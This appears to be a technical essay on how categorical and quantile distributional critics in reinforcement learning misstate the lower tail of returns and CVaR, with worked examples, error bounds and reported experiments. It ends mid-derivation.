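# How approximate distributional critics misstate the lower tail of returns

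## Return distributions, lower quantiles and risk-averse choice

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards how to act. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a critic, a model that predicts how much reward will follow if the agent takes a given action in a given state. An ordinary critic predicts only the average, while a distributional critic predicts the whole probability distribution, so an agent can use it to rank actions by how badly they might turn out. An agent that does this depends heavily on the critic's estimates of rare events, for which there are few examples in the training data.

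Suppose a delivery robot can reach its destination by a corridor or by a ramp. The corridor brings a total reward of 8 or 10 with equal probability. The ramp brings 10 on 98% of trips, but on the other 2% the robot falls and the total is −40. Both routes average exactly 9 (for the ramp, 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 40), so an ordinary critic, which estimates only the average return, gives the robot no reason to prefer either, however accurate it is. But the worst tenth of trips averages 8 in the corridor and 0 on the ramp, where it consists of two falls for every eight good trips. A risk-averse robot should therefore take the corridor, and whether it does depends on whether the critic's output reflects the 2% chance of a fall.

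### The return and its lower tail

The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards from a state and action onward. For an agent that starts in state $s$ with action $a$ and then follows a policy $\pi$, it is

$$Z^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R_{t},$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return is a random variable, and an ordinary critic estimates its mean, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[Z^{\pi}(s,a)]$.

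The *distribution function* $F(z)=P(Z\le z)$ gives the probability that the return ends up at $z$ or below. The *quantile function* runs the other way, from a probability to a return:

$$F^{-1}(\tau)=\inf\{z: F(z)\ge\tau\}.$$

The quantile function at *quantile level* $\tau$ is the smallest value that the return stays at or below with probability at least $\tau$. For the ramp, it equals −40 at every level up to 0.02 and 10 at every higher level.

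A single low quantile is a poor guide to risk. At level 0.1 the ramp's quantile is 10 and the corridor's is 8, so a robot that compared the two would choose the ramp. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, avoids this by averaging all the quantiles up to the chosen level $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(Z)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{0}^{\alpha}F^{-1}(\tau)\,d\tau .$$

CVaR is the average return over the worst $\alpha$ fraction of outcomes. At $\alpha=1$ it is the ordinary mean. At $\alpha=0.1$ it is 8 for the corridor and 0 for the ramp. CVaR at 10% accounts for the fall, but it depends on quantiles at 5%, 1% and below, where a critic has much less information.

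The worst outcomes are in the lower tail when the critic predicts rewards, but in the upper tail when it predicts costs. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a critic that predicts costs, so it averages the quantiles between $\alpha$ and 1.

The return distribution captures only chance in the environment itself, called *aleatoric* uncertainty, as Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) emphasise in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*. It does not capture *epistemic* uncertainty, which is ignorance that more data would remove. If a robot has taken the ramp five times without falling, its critic may well predict 10 with near certainty, just as it would if the ramp were truly safe.

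### How a critic learns a distribution

One could estimate a return distribution by running many episodes to the end and recording what happened. Distributional critics usually rely on a recursion instead, the *distributional Bellman equation*:

$$Z^{\pi}(s,a)\overset{D}{=}R(s,a)+\gamma Z^{\pi}(S',A').$$

Here $S'$ is the next state, $A'$ is the action the policy takes there, and $D$ denotes equality in distribution. The return from the current state and action has the same distribution as the immediate reward plus the discounted return from the next state and action.

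To train on this equation, the algorithm observes one step with reward $r$, takes the critic's predicted return distribution at the next state, and moves every return $z$ in it to $r+\gamma z$. The resulting distribution is the training target for the current state. Making targets from the critic's own predictions is called *bootstrapping*, which is different from the statistical bootstrap, a resampling method.

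The target usually has a shape that the critic cannot output, because a critic has finitely many numbers with which to describe a distribution. So there is a second step, the *projection*, which replaces the target $\nu$ by the nearest distribution in the set $\mathcal{P}$ that the critic can represent:

$$\Pi\nu=\arg\min_{\mu\in\mathcal{P}} d(\nu,\mu).$$

Groom, Darvariu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard update in just these terms, a Bellman target followed by a projection, and they stress that the choice of distance $d$ matters. The usual one is the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures the gaps between two quantile functions. Write $g(\tau)=F_{\mu}^{-1}(\tau)-F_{\nu}^{-1}(\tau)$ for the gap at level $\tau$. The distance is then

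$$W_{p}(\mu,\nu)=\Big(\int_{0}^{1}|g(\tau)|^{p}\,d\tau\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The Wasserstein distance $W_p$ is the average gap between the quantile functions over all levels when $p=1$, and the largest gap at any level when $p=\infty$. A small average gap still allows a large error in the tail. Suppose a critic misses the fall and predicts a return of 10 for the ramp with certainty. Its quantile function then differs from the true one by 50 over 2% of the levels, so $W_1$ is only 1, but its CVaR at 10% is 10 when the true value is 0. The error in CVaR at level $\alpha$ is at most $W_1/\alpha$, and this example reaches that bound.

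The theory favours Wasserstein distances because of a result by Bellemare and colleagues. Write $\mathcal{T}^{\pi}$ for the operation on the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. For a fixed policy, applying $\mathcal{T}^{\pi}$ to two sets of predicted distributions shrinks the largest Wasserstein distance between them, over all states and actions, by at least the factor $\gamma$. Repeated application therefore converges to a single *fixed point*, a set of distributions that a further round leaves unchanged, and without projection that fixed point is the true return distribution. A real critic projects after every round, so at best it converges to a solution of

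$$\hat\eta=\Pi\,\mathcal{T}^{\pi}\hat\eta ,$$

which is in general a different thing. The guarantee also weakens once the policy changes during training. Bellemare and colleagues show that if the agent always takes the action with the highest predicted mean, the means still converge, but the distributions around them need not settle.

### Three standard critics

The critics that recur in this literature differ in what they output and what they hold fixed. An *atom* is a return value to which a critic's distribution assigns probability.

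Bellemare and colleagues introduced C51, a *categorical critic*, which holds the atoms fixed and learns their probabilities. Its atoms are 51 evenly spaced return values from −10 to 10, 0.4 apart, and for each action the network outputs 51 probabilities that sum to 1. When a target return falls between two atoms, projection splits its probability between them in proportion to closeness. A target return of 2.98, for example, gives 55% of its probability to the atom at 2.8 and 45% to the atom at 3.2. Any probability beyond the ends of the grid goes to the nearest end atom. Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) proved in *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that this projection and the Bellman step together still converge for a fixed policy. The proof uses the Cramér distance, which compares distribution functions, rather than the Wasserstein distance, which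 compares quantile functions.

QR-DQN swaps the two roles. It is a *quantile critic*, from Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*. The network outputs $N$ return values $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$, each with the same fixed probability $1/N$, and training moves the values. Since each value stands for a slice of the distribution of width $1/N$, the best place for it in the $W_1$ sense is the quantile at the middle of the slice, at level

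$$\hat\tau_i=\frac{2i-1}{2N}.$$

The designer sets the number of levels, which was 200 in the paper's Atari experiments, and does not need to choose a return range in advance.

*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) introduces the *implicit quantile network* (IQN), which takes a state and a level $\tau$ between 0 and 1 as inputs and returns the estimated quantile at that level for each action. Training draws new levels at random from the whole interval. Neither atoms nor levels are fixed, and the accuracy of the estimated quantile curve depends on the size of the network and the amount of training.

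### Computing CVaR from the output

With a categorical critic the agent adds up probability from the bottom of the grid until it has collected $\alpha$. If atom $z_k$ is the one at which the running total reaches $\alpha$, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}=\frac{1}{\alpha}\left[\sum_{i<k}p_i z_i+\Big(\alpha-\sum_{i<k}p_i\Big)z_k\right].$$

C51's grid stops at −10 and cannot represent a return of −40, so this example uses a grid from −50 to 50 in steps of 2. An accurate critic assigns probability 0.02 to −40 and 0.98 to 10. The average over the worst 10% of outcomes includes all of the probability at −40 and 0.08 of the probability at 10, which gives (−0.8 + 0.8)/0.1 = 0, the correct answer.

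To estimate CVaR, an agent with a quantile critic averages the lowest $\alpha N$ outputs. With 51 quantiles and $\alpha=0.1$ that is 5.1 outputs, so the estimate depends on about five numbers. Their levels are 1/102 (about 0.98%), 3/102, 5/102, 7/102 and 9/102, and no output describes the quantile function below the first level. For the ramp the five values should be −40, 10, 10, 10 and 10, which average 0. (Including a tenth of the sixth value raises the average to 0.2.) Only the first value lowers the estimate. If training has moved that value only to −20, the estimated CVaR is 4 instead of 0, while the mean of all 51 outputs shifts by about 0.4. With 200 quantiles the estimate would depend on 20 numbers, the lowest at level 0.25%.

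A larger $\alpha$ makes the calculation steadier and the agent less cautious. Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, describe 0.25 as a common choice. With 51 quantiles, this uses about 13 values. A smaller share of them comes from the far tail than with a lower $\alpha$, and the far tail is where comparisons with simulated returns give the most reason to doubt the estimates.

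With IQN the agent asks only for the levels it needs. It draws $K$ numbers $\tilde\tau_k$ uniformly between 0 and 1, multiplies each by $\alpha$, and averages the network's answers:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}Z_{\alpha\tilde\tau_k}(s,a).$$

Dabney and colleagues formulate this for a family of risk measures that reweight the quantile levels, and multiplying the levels by $\alpha$ gives CVaR. Drawing the levels at random also adds noise. Suppose IQN has learned the ramp's return distribution perfectly and the agent draws eight levels between 0 and 0.1. Each has a one-in-five chance of landing at or below 0.02, so about 17% of the time ($0.8^8$) none of them does, the estimate is 10, and the robot takes the ramp. With 32 draws this happens less than once in a thousand decisions, and evenly spaced levels would remove the randomness entirely.

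The same approach extends to agents with continuous actions, such as motor torques. *DSAC* (Ma, Chen et al., 2025) pairs a quantile critic with a separately trained policy that can optimize CVaR or other risk measures instead of the mean.

### Four kinds of error

Rowland and colleagues list the approximations that a working algorithm makes to the exact Bellman recursion: a restricted family of distributions, sampled transitions, projection, and gradient steps on a loss. Errors in a learned lower tail come from roughly the same sources. The robot may take the ramp if an error makes the tail look too good, or refuse a safe route if an error makes it look too bad.

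The critic cannot represent some distributions. When each of its 51 atoms has probability 1/51, or about 1.96%, it cannot assign a fall a probability of 0.5%. It can only leave the fall out or make it about four times too likely.

Repeated projection adds a second error on top, because each round starts from the already distorted output of the previous one. For a quantile critic the size of the problem has a simple bound. Let $\eta^{\pi}$ be the true return distributions, $\varepsilon$ the distance between them and their own projection, and $d$ the largest $W_\infty$ distance over states and actions. Since $\eta^{\pi}=\mathcal{T}^{\pi}\eta^{\pi}$,

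$$d(\hat\eta,\eta^{\pi})\le d(\Pi\mathcal{T}^{\pi}\hat\eta,\Pi\mathcal{T}^{\pi}\eta^{\pi})+d(\Pi\eta^{\pi},\eta^{\pi})\le\gamma\, d(\hat\eta,\eta^{\pi})+\varepsilon ,$$

and therefore $d(\hat\eta,\eta^{\pi})\le\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$ the fixed point can be up to 100 times as far from the truth as a single projection would put it. That is a worst case, and often a very pessimistic one. Cheng, Peng and Zhang (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, bound $\varepsilon$ by the largest change in the true quantile function over a step of $1/(2N)$ in level. The error then vanishes as $N$ grows, provided the quantile function is continuous. They guarantee this by assuming rewards with a continuous density, which rules out a sudden drop like the ramp's.

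Too few samples can make the CVaR estimate wrong even when the critic has unlimited resolution. In 100 trips over the ramp, the expected number of falls is two, but there is a 13% chance of seeing none, in which case a critic that fits those trips exactly puts the CVaR at 10. There is a 14% chance of seeing four or more, which gives a CVaR of −10 or worse. Adding quantiles does not correct these errors. Cheng and colleagues find that the sampling part of the error, measured at the worst level, grows roughly as $\sqrt{N/n}$ for $N$ quantiles and $n$ samples of each state and action, so adding quantiles without adding data loosens the guarantee.

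The neural network and its moving targets are the last source of error, and the hardest to express as a formula. The theorems of Cheng and colleagues, like the convergence proofs of Rowland and colleagues, concern critics that store a separate distribution for every state. A network shares its weights across states, so an update after a fall on one ramp also shifts the predictions for other ramps and for corridors. The targets also change as the critic does. C51 and QR-DQN slow this down by computing targets from an older copy of the network, but errors in that copy's tail still carry over into the next targets.

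## Fixed supports: returns outside the range and probability spread between atoms

The fixed atoms of a categorical critic such as C51 distort the lower tail in two opposite ways. A loss beyond the lowest atom appears smaller than it is. When a return falls between two atoms, it appears more uncertain than it is.

### The projection, step by step

Take C51's grid, with $V_{\min}=-10$, $V_{\max}=10$ and spacing $\Delta=0.4$. The agent receives a reward of −1 and arrives in a new state, where the critic predicts probability $p_j$ on each atom $z_j$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the algorithm builds the training target in three steps:

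1. It moves every atom to $r+\gamma z_j$. The atom at 2.8 moves to 1.772, and the atom at −10 moves to −10.9.
2. It clips the results to the range. The value −10.9 becomes −10, while 1.772 stays where it is.
3. It divides each probability between the two nearest atoms. The value 1.772 lies 43% of the way from 1.6 to 2.0, so the atom at 2.0 receives 43% of the probability and the atom at 1.6 receives 57%.

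*XQCfD* (2026), which presents a recent actor-critic algorithm, compresses all of this into one line. In the notation used here, the target probability on atom $z_i$ is

$$m_i=\sum_j p_j\left[1-\frac{\big|\,[r+\gamma z_j]_{V_{\min}}^{V_{\max}}-z_i\big|}{\Delta}\right]_0^1 ,$$

where $[x]_a^b$ means $x$ clipped to the interval from $a$ to $b$. Training then adjusts the network to bring its output closer to $m$. The loss depends on the target only through $m$, so further training cannot recover anything that clipping removed.

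### Returns outside the range

Suppose an action has a return of −40 with probability 0.02 and 6 otherwise. Clipping to the grid from −10 to 10 moves the −40 to −10.

| | True return | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.08 | 5.68 |
| CVaR at 5% | −12.4 | −0.4 |

The mean is off by 0.6 and the CVaR by 12. An agent that ranks actions by CVaR at 5% should choose a safe action that always returns −2 over this risky one, but with the clipped distribution it chooses the risky one.

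The ratio between the two errors is no accident. Let $S=\mathbb{E}[\max(V_{\min}-Z,0)]$ be the average amount by which the return falls below the grid, counting zero when it does not. Clipping at the bottom raises the mean by $S$. If the probability below the grid is at most $\alpha$, all of the error lies within the worst $\alpha$ of outcomes, and CVaR averages it over that fraction alone:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\text{clipped})-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac{S}{\alpha}.$$

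Here $S$ is 0.02 × 30 = 0.6, and dividing it by 0.05 gives 12. If the probability of a return below the grid exceeds $\alpha$, the estimate is $V_{\min}$, whether the actual returns there are −11 or −11,000.

An error of 0.6 in the mean is easy to miss when checking the critic against simulated episodes. The standard deviation of this return is about 6.4, so the average of 100 episodes has a standard error of 0.64, which is larger than the error itself. Clipping at the top can also cancel the error in the mean. If the return is −40 with probability 0.02, 40 with probability 0.02 and 6 otherwise, clipping both ends leaves the mean at 5.76 but raises CVaR at 5% from −12.4 to −0.4.

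Checking for probability piled up on the lowest atom helps only near the accident. Suppose the loss of 40 comes after ten steps without reward. If the accident happens, the true return from the start is about −36.2. The critic clips the loss to −10 at the state where it occurs and then discounts it, which gives about −9.0 ten steps earlier. This understated loss falls within the grid's range, so it looks like an ordinary prediction.

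Designers often set the range by hand for each task, as in the C51 experiments of *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026). The policy in those experiments uses only the mean of the distribution, so truncation affects it through $S$ rather than $S/\alpha$. A range that works well for such a policy may therefore be much too narrow for a risk-averse one.

### Probability spread between atoms

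Inside the range, dividing a probability between neighbouring atoms preserves the mean, a property that *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states with just this condition on the range. It does not preserve the variance. If a target return $y$ lies between atoms $z_i$ and $z_{i+1}$, replacing it by the two atoms adds a variance of

$$(y-z_i)(z_{i+1}-y)\le\frac{\Delta^2}{4},$$

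with the maximum halfway between them.

One such addition is tiny: with a spacing of 0.4 it is at most 0.04. But bootstrapping carries it backwards. Each backup multiplies the returns by $\gamma$, and so multiplies the excess variance already in them by $\gamma^2$, before projection adds some more. If $e_k$ is the largest excess variance over all states and actions after $k$ rounds, then

$$e_{k+1}\le\gamma^2e_k+\frac{\Delta^2}{4},\qquad\text{so in the limit}\qquad e\le\frac{\Delta^2}{4(1-\gamma^2)}.$$

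For $\Delta=0.4$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the limit on the variance is 0.16/0.0796, or about 2.01. The critic's distribution can therefore have a standard deviation of up to about 1.4 even when the true return is certain.

Some reward sequences come very close to this limit. For example, if the rewards alternate forever between 0.2 and −0.2, starting with 0.2, the return is certain and equals about 0.1. The atom at 0 moves to 0.2, exactly halfway between two atoms, and its neighbours also land near the middle of a gap. The same happens in the other direction at the next step. The fixed point has a variance of 2.00 and a roughly normal shape, so its CVaR at 5% is about 2.9 below the true return.

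A constant reward of 0.05 produces a much smaller error. The true return is 5, and the atoms near it barely move at each step. The fixed point puts half the probability on 4.8 and half on 5.2, which gives a standard deviation of only 0.2. The size of this error therefore depends on how the rewards line up with the grid, which is unrelated to risk.

The direction of the error is predictable, though. Spreading probability around an unchanged mean can lower CVaR but never raise it, while clipping at the bottom of the range can raise CVaR but never lower it. Other risk-averse scores respond similarly. In *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments*, Kang and Kwon (2026) rank candidate actions using a categorical critic and a formula that gives extra weight to low returns. They prove that the idealized form of their score never favours the more dispersed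 of two distributions with equal means. An agent using this idealized score could therefore reject an action with a certain return because the grid makes that return look uncertain. Their proof that the discretization error vanishes as the number of atoms grows also requires targets inside the range and a smooth distribution function.

*A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites the added variance and a lack of guaranteed convergence as reasons why later methods turned to quantile functions. The convergence claim is overstated, at least for a fixed policy.

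### What the convergence theorems guarantee

The convergence proof that Rowland and colleagues published in 2018 measures error by the Cramér distance,

$$\ell_2(\mu,\nu)=\left(\int\big(F_\mu(x)-F_\nu(x)\big)^2dx\right)^{1/2}.$$

In this distance, a Bellman backup followed by the categorical projection shrinks the gap between two sets of predictions by at least a factor $\sqrt\gamma$. Repeated rounds therefore lead to a single fixed point $\hat\eta$. If every true return distribution lies inside the grid, the fixed point satisfies

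$$\ell_2^2(\hat\eta,\eta^\pi)\le\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

at every state and action. The error vanishes as the grid becomes finer.

For sampled data, the proof covers critics that update their stored distributions by averaging, but Rowland and colleagues left open whether C51's gradient update converges. For an agent that improves its policy as it learns, their theorem also requires that no target leaves the range. The argument relies on projection preserving the mean, and clipping a target changes its mean.

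They do have a version of the error bound for returns outside the grid. If at most a probability $q$ lies outside, and no further than $\delta$ from the ends, the bound becomes

$$\ell_2^2(\hat\eta,\eta^\pi)\le\frac{\Delta+2q^2\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the example with a loss of −40, $q$ is 0.02 and $\delta$ is 30. The extra term is 0.024 and the spacing is 0.4, so the bound on the squared distance rises by only 6%, but the same truncation changes CVaR at 5% by 12.

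This happens because the Cramér distance squares the difference in probability. Moving a probability $q$ over a distance $D$ contributes $q^2D$ to the squared Cramér distance but $qD/\alpha$ to the error in CVaR at level $\alpha$. If $q = 0.001$, $D = 1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, these contributions are 0.001 and 100.

*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) converts a bound on the Cramér distance $\ell_2$ into a looser one on the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, using the inequality $W_1\le\sqrt{R}\,\ell_2$, where $R$ is the width of the range. The earlier limit of $W_1/\alpha$ on the error in CVaR then applies. With C51's grid and a discount factor of 0.99, the 2018 bound allows a Cramér distance of 6.3, and therefore a Wasserstein distance of up to 28, on a grid only 20 wide. The theorem shows that the error disappears in the limit, but at these settings it guarantees nothing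 about the tail.

In *Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, Rowland, Wenliang and colleagues (2024) studied how many sampled transitions are needed to estimate whole return distributions. They assume rewards between 0 and 1 and use a grid that covers every possible return, from 0 to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so no return is truncated. Their algorithm solves for the categorical fixed point directly as a system of linear equations. It reaches a Wasserstein error of $\varepsilon$ with a number of samples per state that grows as $\varepsilon^{-2}(1-\gamma)^{-3}$, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the known lower bound, which holds even for estimating only the mean.

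In this average sense, learning the distribution takes hardly more data than learning the mean. Estimating the tail accurately takes more data and more atoms. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the theorem requires 40,001 atoms and still allows an error of 20 in CVaR at 5%. Reducing that error to 1 with the same theorem requires $\varepsilon=0.05$, which means 400 times as many samples and about 16 million atoms. These numbers are sufficient and probably far larger than necessary, but the example with the loss of −40 does attain the factor $1/\alpha$.

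### A wide range or a fine grid

With a fixed number of atoms, widening the range widens the gaps between them. A grid of 51 atoms from −50 to 50 has atoms at −40 and 6, so it represents the return from the truncation example exactly, with the correct CVaR of −12.4. But its spacing is 2 instead of 0.4, which raises the bound on the spurious standard deviation from 1.4 to 7.1. Keeping the spacing at 0.4 over the wider range requires 251 atoms.

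Most networks can handle 251 outputs per action. Choosing the range is harder because the designer has to know the largest possible loss, and the range of possible returns grows with the discount factor. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the range ten times as wide for the same rewards. Accumulated variance also decays more slowly, so keeping the same bound on the standard deviation takes about 32 times as many atoms.

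Rowland and colleagues found the same trade-off in 2024 when they compared the categorical fixed point with a quantile method on small environments whose true return distributions they estimated by simulation. The quantile method generally had the smaller Wasserstein error with few atoms and low discount factors, because it could move its atoms to where the probability was. The categorical method generally did better with more atoms or higher discount factors. It also improved when they fitted the grid to the smallest and largest rewards in the environment.

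### Learning the endpoints

If the right range is unknown, an algorithm can try to learn it. Chang, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning*, propose DySEL, in which a second network outputs the grid's two endpoints while the critic trains. The number of bins stays fixed, so a narrower range gives a finer grid.

One might use DySEL's method for choosing a range in a critic such as C51, although DySEL itself does not learn a return distribution. It builds on HL-Gauss, which places a normal curve around an ordinary target for the mean return and trains the critic to reproduce that curve as a histogram. The width of the curve is a setting and carries no information about risk.

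The method starts from a bound on the squared error of the critic's mean. Let $M$ be the larger of $|V_{\min}|$ and $|V_{\max}|$, $y$ the target for the mean, $q$ the histogram made from it, and $h$ the critic's output. In slightly simplified form,

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_h[z]-y\big)^2\le 4M^2\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,h)+2\big(\mathbb{E}_q[z]-y\big)^2 .$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions. For the same mismatch, the first term is smaller when the range is narrow, and is 100 times as large with endpoints at ±100 as at ±10. The second term is the bias from cutting off part of the curve, which shrinks as the range widens.

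Minimizing the bound directly is unstable, so Chang and colleagues replace the second term by a constraint. The *leaked probability*, the part of the normal curve that falls outside the endpoints, may not exceed 0.005. Training minimizes

$$\kappa M+\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\mathrm{CE}(q,h)+\lambda\,(\text{leaked probability}-0.005),$$

where CE is the usual cross-entropy loss and $\kappa$ a weight chosen for each task. The multiplier $\lambda$ grows while the leak exceeds the limit and shrinks otherwise.

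The DySEL experiments covered 11 simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with ten training runs of three million steps for each. The baseline was HL-Gauss with fixed endpoints at −100 and 100. Rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so no return can exceed 100. The baseline therefore truncates practically nothing, but with 128 bins, each bin is about 1.6 wide. DySEL started with a range of −10 to 10, so its bins were initially ten times narrower.

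DySEL matched the fixed range on most tasks and clearly beat it on some, especially those with a simulated humanoid. On two tasks, neither version improved on an ordinary critic. On some tasks, including humanoid-run, Chang and colleagues got better results from the baseline when they replaced its fixed range of ±100 with the final range DySEL had learned. This worked less well on fish-swim and humanoid-stand, where the range kept growing during training. Both parts of the objective were necessary. Without the penalty on width, the endpoints diverged, and without the constraint, the range became too narrow on tasks such as cheetah-run.

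The gains are probably somewhat overstated, as Chang and colleagues point out, because they chose $\kappa$ on the same runs they report. The learned ranges were also almost symmetric around zero, so in tasks whose rewards are never negative, nearly half the bins cover impossible returns.

None of these experiments tests a rare, very large loss. A limit on leaked probability gives little protection against one because it doesn't restrict how far returns can fall outside the grid. Suppose a return is −200 with probability 0.004 and 6 otherwise, and the grid ends at −10. The leak is 0.004, below the limit of 0.005, so this grid satisfies the constraint. Yet the critic's CVaR at 5% is 4.7, when the true value is −10.5.

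Chang and colleagues justify the constraint by writing the truncation bias as the probability that falls outside the range times the distance between the averages inside and outside it. They argue that this distance stays bounded because a normal curve has thin tails. That is reasonable for a curve whose width the designer controls, but return distributions are not guaranteed to have thin tails.

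A sudden accident is a problem even for DySEL. If the target is −40, the lower endpoint is −10, and the normal curve has the minimum standard deviation of 0.3, the curve is centered 100 standard deviations outside the range. Moving the endpoint a little leaves the leak at 1, so the constraint's gradient is practically zero and does not push the endpoint outward. The published code also updates $\lambda$ from the leak averaged over a batch. If one target in 500 lies far outside the range and the rest do not leak, the average is 0.002 and $\lambda$ shrinks.

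A constraint on the shortfall $S$ would work better, because the error in CVaR is $S/\alpha$ as long as no more than $\alpha$ of the probability lies below the grid. Keeping $S$ below 0.05 would then keep the error in 5% CVaR below 1. However, estimating $S$ requires data on rare losses below the grid.

### Grids and particles in tree search

Another option is to use the observed returns as atoms. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches in Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating many possible futures from the current state and collecting the results in a tree. Its CATSO algorithm keeps a categorical distribution for each action in the tree and adds every simulated return to the nearest atom. PATSO stores the simulated returns as particles and, when it reaches its particle limit, merges the two closest particles into their weighted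 average.

Both algorithms choose actions by CVaR plus an exploration bonus. They pass a single number up the tree rather than a distribution, so the variance from repeated projection does not build up as it does in C51. Trinh and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated value of the starting state shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ after $n$ simulations, apart from a bias of order $\Delta/\alpha$ for CATSO and a similar bias from merging in PATSO.

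The factor $1/\alpha$ in CATSO's bias seems to overstate the error for returns inside the grid. Rounding to the nearest atom moves each return by at most half the spacing, so it moves every quantile, and hence CVaR at any level, by at most that much. These errors can add up over the depth of the tree, but they do not grow as $\alpha$ shrinks. The half-spacing limit does not apply to returns outside the grid, because truncation can move them further.

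The proof for CATSO assumes a fixed grid, but Trinh and colleagues didn't use one in their experiments because a sensible range was hard to choose in advance. They started with a range of 0 to 0.01 and expanded the grid whenever a simulated return fell outside it. Their results therefore compare an expanding grid with a limited set of particles. Each of the five environments offers a safe option and a risky one. They ran every algorithm with 50 random seeds and estimated the CVaR of the recommended behaviour from 200 further simulations each time. The value gap in the table is the difference between the correct risk-adjusted value of the starting state and the planner's estimate of it.

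| Environment (CVaR level) | CVaR of return: CATSO | CVaR of return: PATSO | Value gap: CATSO | Value gap: PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky Treasure (25%) | 2.000 | 2.000 | 0.020 | 0.000 |
| Autonomous Vehicle (5%) | −31.368 | −28.240 | 1.428 | 5.059 |
| Risky Shortcut (5%) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.528 | 2.748 |
| Betting Game (25%) | −5.613 | −13.714 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Guarded Maze (25%) | −0.042 | −0.039 | 0.012 | 0.033 |

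Which representation did better depended on the environment. On the road network of Autonomous Vehicle, PATSO, which uses particles, never met the worst outcome, while CATSO, which uses the expanding grid, met it in an average of 3.4 of 200 simulations. In the Betting Game, the expanding grid led to 2.0 bankruptcies and particles to 8.5, though the grid's results varied a great deal between seeds. Planners that store only average returns did worse than both on CVaR in every environment.

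In all three environments where the CVaR of the return differs, the algorithm with the smaller value gap made the worse choices. This may be partly because the planners apply CVaR anew at every step of the tree, whereas the evaluation takes the CVaR of the total return. An algorithm can also estimate the value of the starting state accurately and still rank the actions incorrectly.

CATSO also introduces error in the tail by starting with one imaginary observation on every atom. With 100 atoms and 1,000 real visits to an action, the imaginary observations make up about 9% of the distribution. If the real returns all lie in the upper half of the grid, the 50 imaginary observations in the lower half make up about nine-tenths of the worst 5%, and the action looks far riskier than it would from the real returns alone. The effect fades with more visits but persists for rarely visited actions.

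An expanding grid handles a rare, very large loss better than DySEL's constraint if the loss occurs in at least one simulation. A single return of −200, however improbable, stretches the range to −200 and widens all the gaps between atoms. PATSO can keep that return as a separate particle without coarsening the rest, because it merges isolated values last. However, merging pulls nearby tail values together, which can raise the estimated CVaR but never lower it.

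## Finite quantile levels: rare losses that repeated projection erases or inflates

A quantile critic with $m$ atoms can represent a loss of any size, but projection rounds the probability of that loss to a multiple of $1/m$. A single rounding does little harm, but bootstrapping repeats it at every step, often with errors in the same direction. The estimate of a risk that builds up over a long episode can therefore fall to zero or become much too large.

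### Projection as rounding

The quantile projection reads off the target's quantile function at $m$ levels and puts an atom at each result:

$$\Pi_m\nu=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\delta_{F_\nu^{-1}(\tau_i)},\qquad \tau_i=\frac{2i-1}{2m},$$

where $\delta_x$ stands for a distribution with all its probability at $x$. If the worst outcome has probability $p$, atom $i$ lands on it whenever $\tau_i\le p$. The number of atoms on the worst outcome is therefore

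$$k=\left\lfloor mp+\tfrac12\right\rfloor ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. An outcome less likely than $1/(2m)$ gets no atom at all. That limit is 0.98% with 51 quantiles and 0.25% with 200, and it is the same for a loss of 40 as for a loss of 40 million.

Learning from sampled transitions gives the same result. The basic update rule for quantile critics is *quantile temporal-difference learning*, or QTD. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2023) studies its simplest form, with a separate table entry for every state. After each transition, QTD raises the estimate at level $\tau_i$ by a small step times $\tau_i$, and lowers it by the same step times the fraction of target returns that lie below it. The distance between a target return and the estimate has no effect. Suppose one transition in 200 is a catastrophe and all the others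 lead to a return of 0. If the lowest of 51 estimates has dropped below 0, the 199 ordinary transitions push it up by 0.0098 steps each, or 1.95 in total, while the catastrophe pushes it down by only 0.99, so the estimate climbs back to 0.

### A small risk on each of 100 steps

Suppose an episode lasts up to 100 steps, and each step has a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends the episode with a return of −100. An episode without a catastrophe has a return of 0. There is no discounting, and the critic computes every backup from the true probabilities, so there is no sampling noise or network error. The true chance of a catastrophe during the episode is $1-0.995^{100}$, or 39.4%.

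Let $k_n$ be the number of atoms at −100 when $n$ steps remain, starting from $k_0=0$. One step earlier, the target puts probability $0.005+0.995\,k_n/m$ on the catastrophe. Projection turns this into

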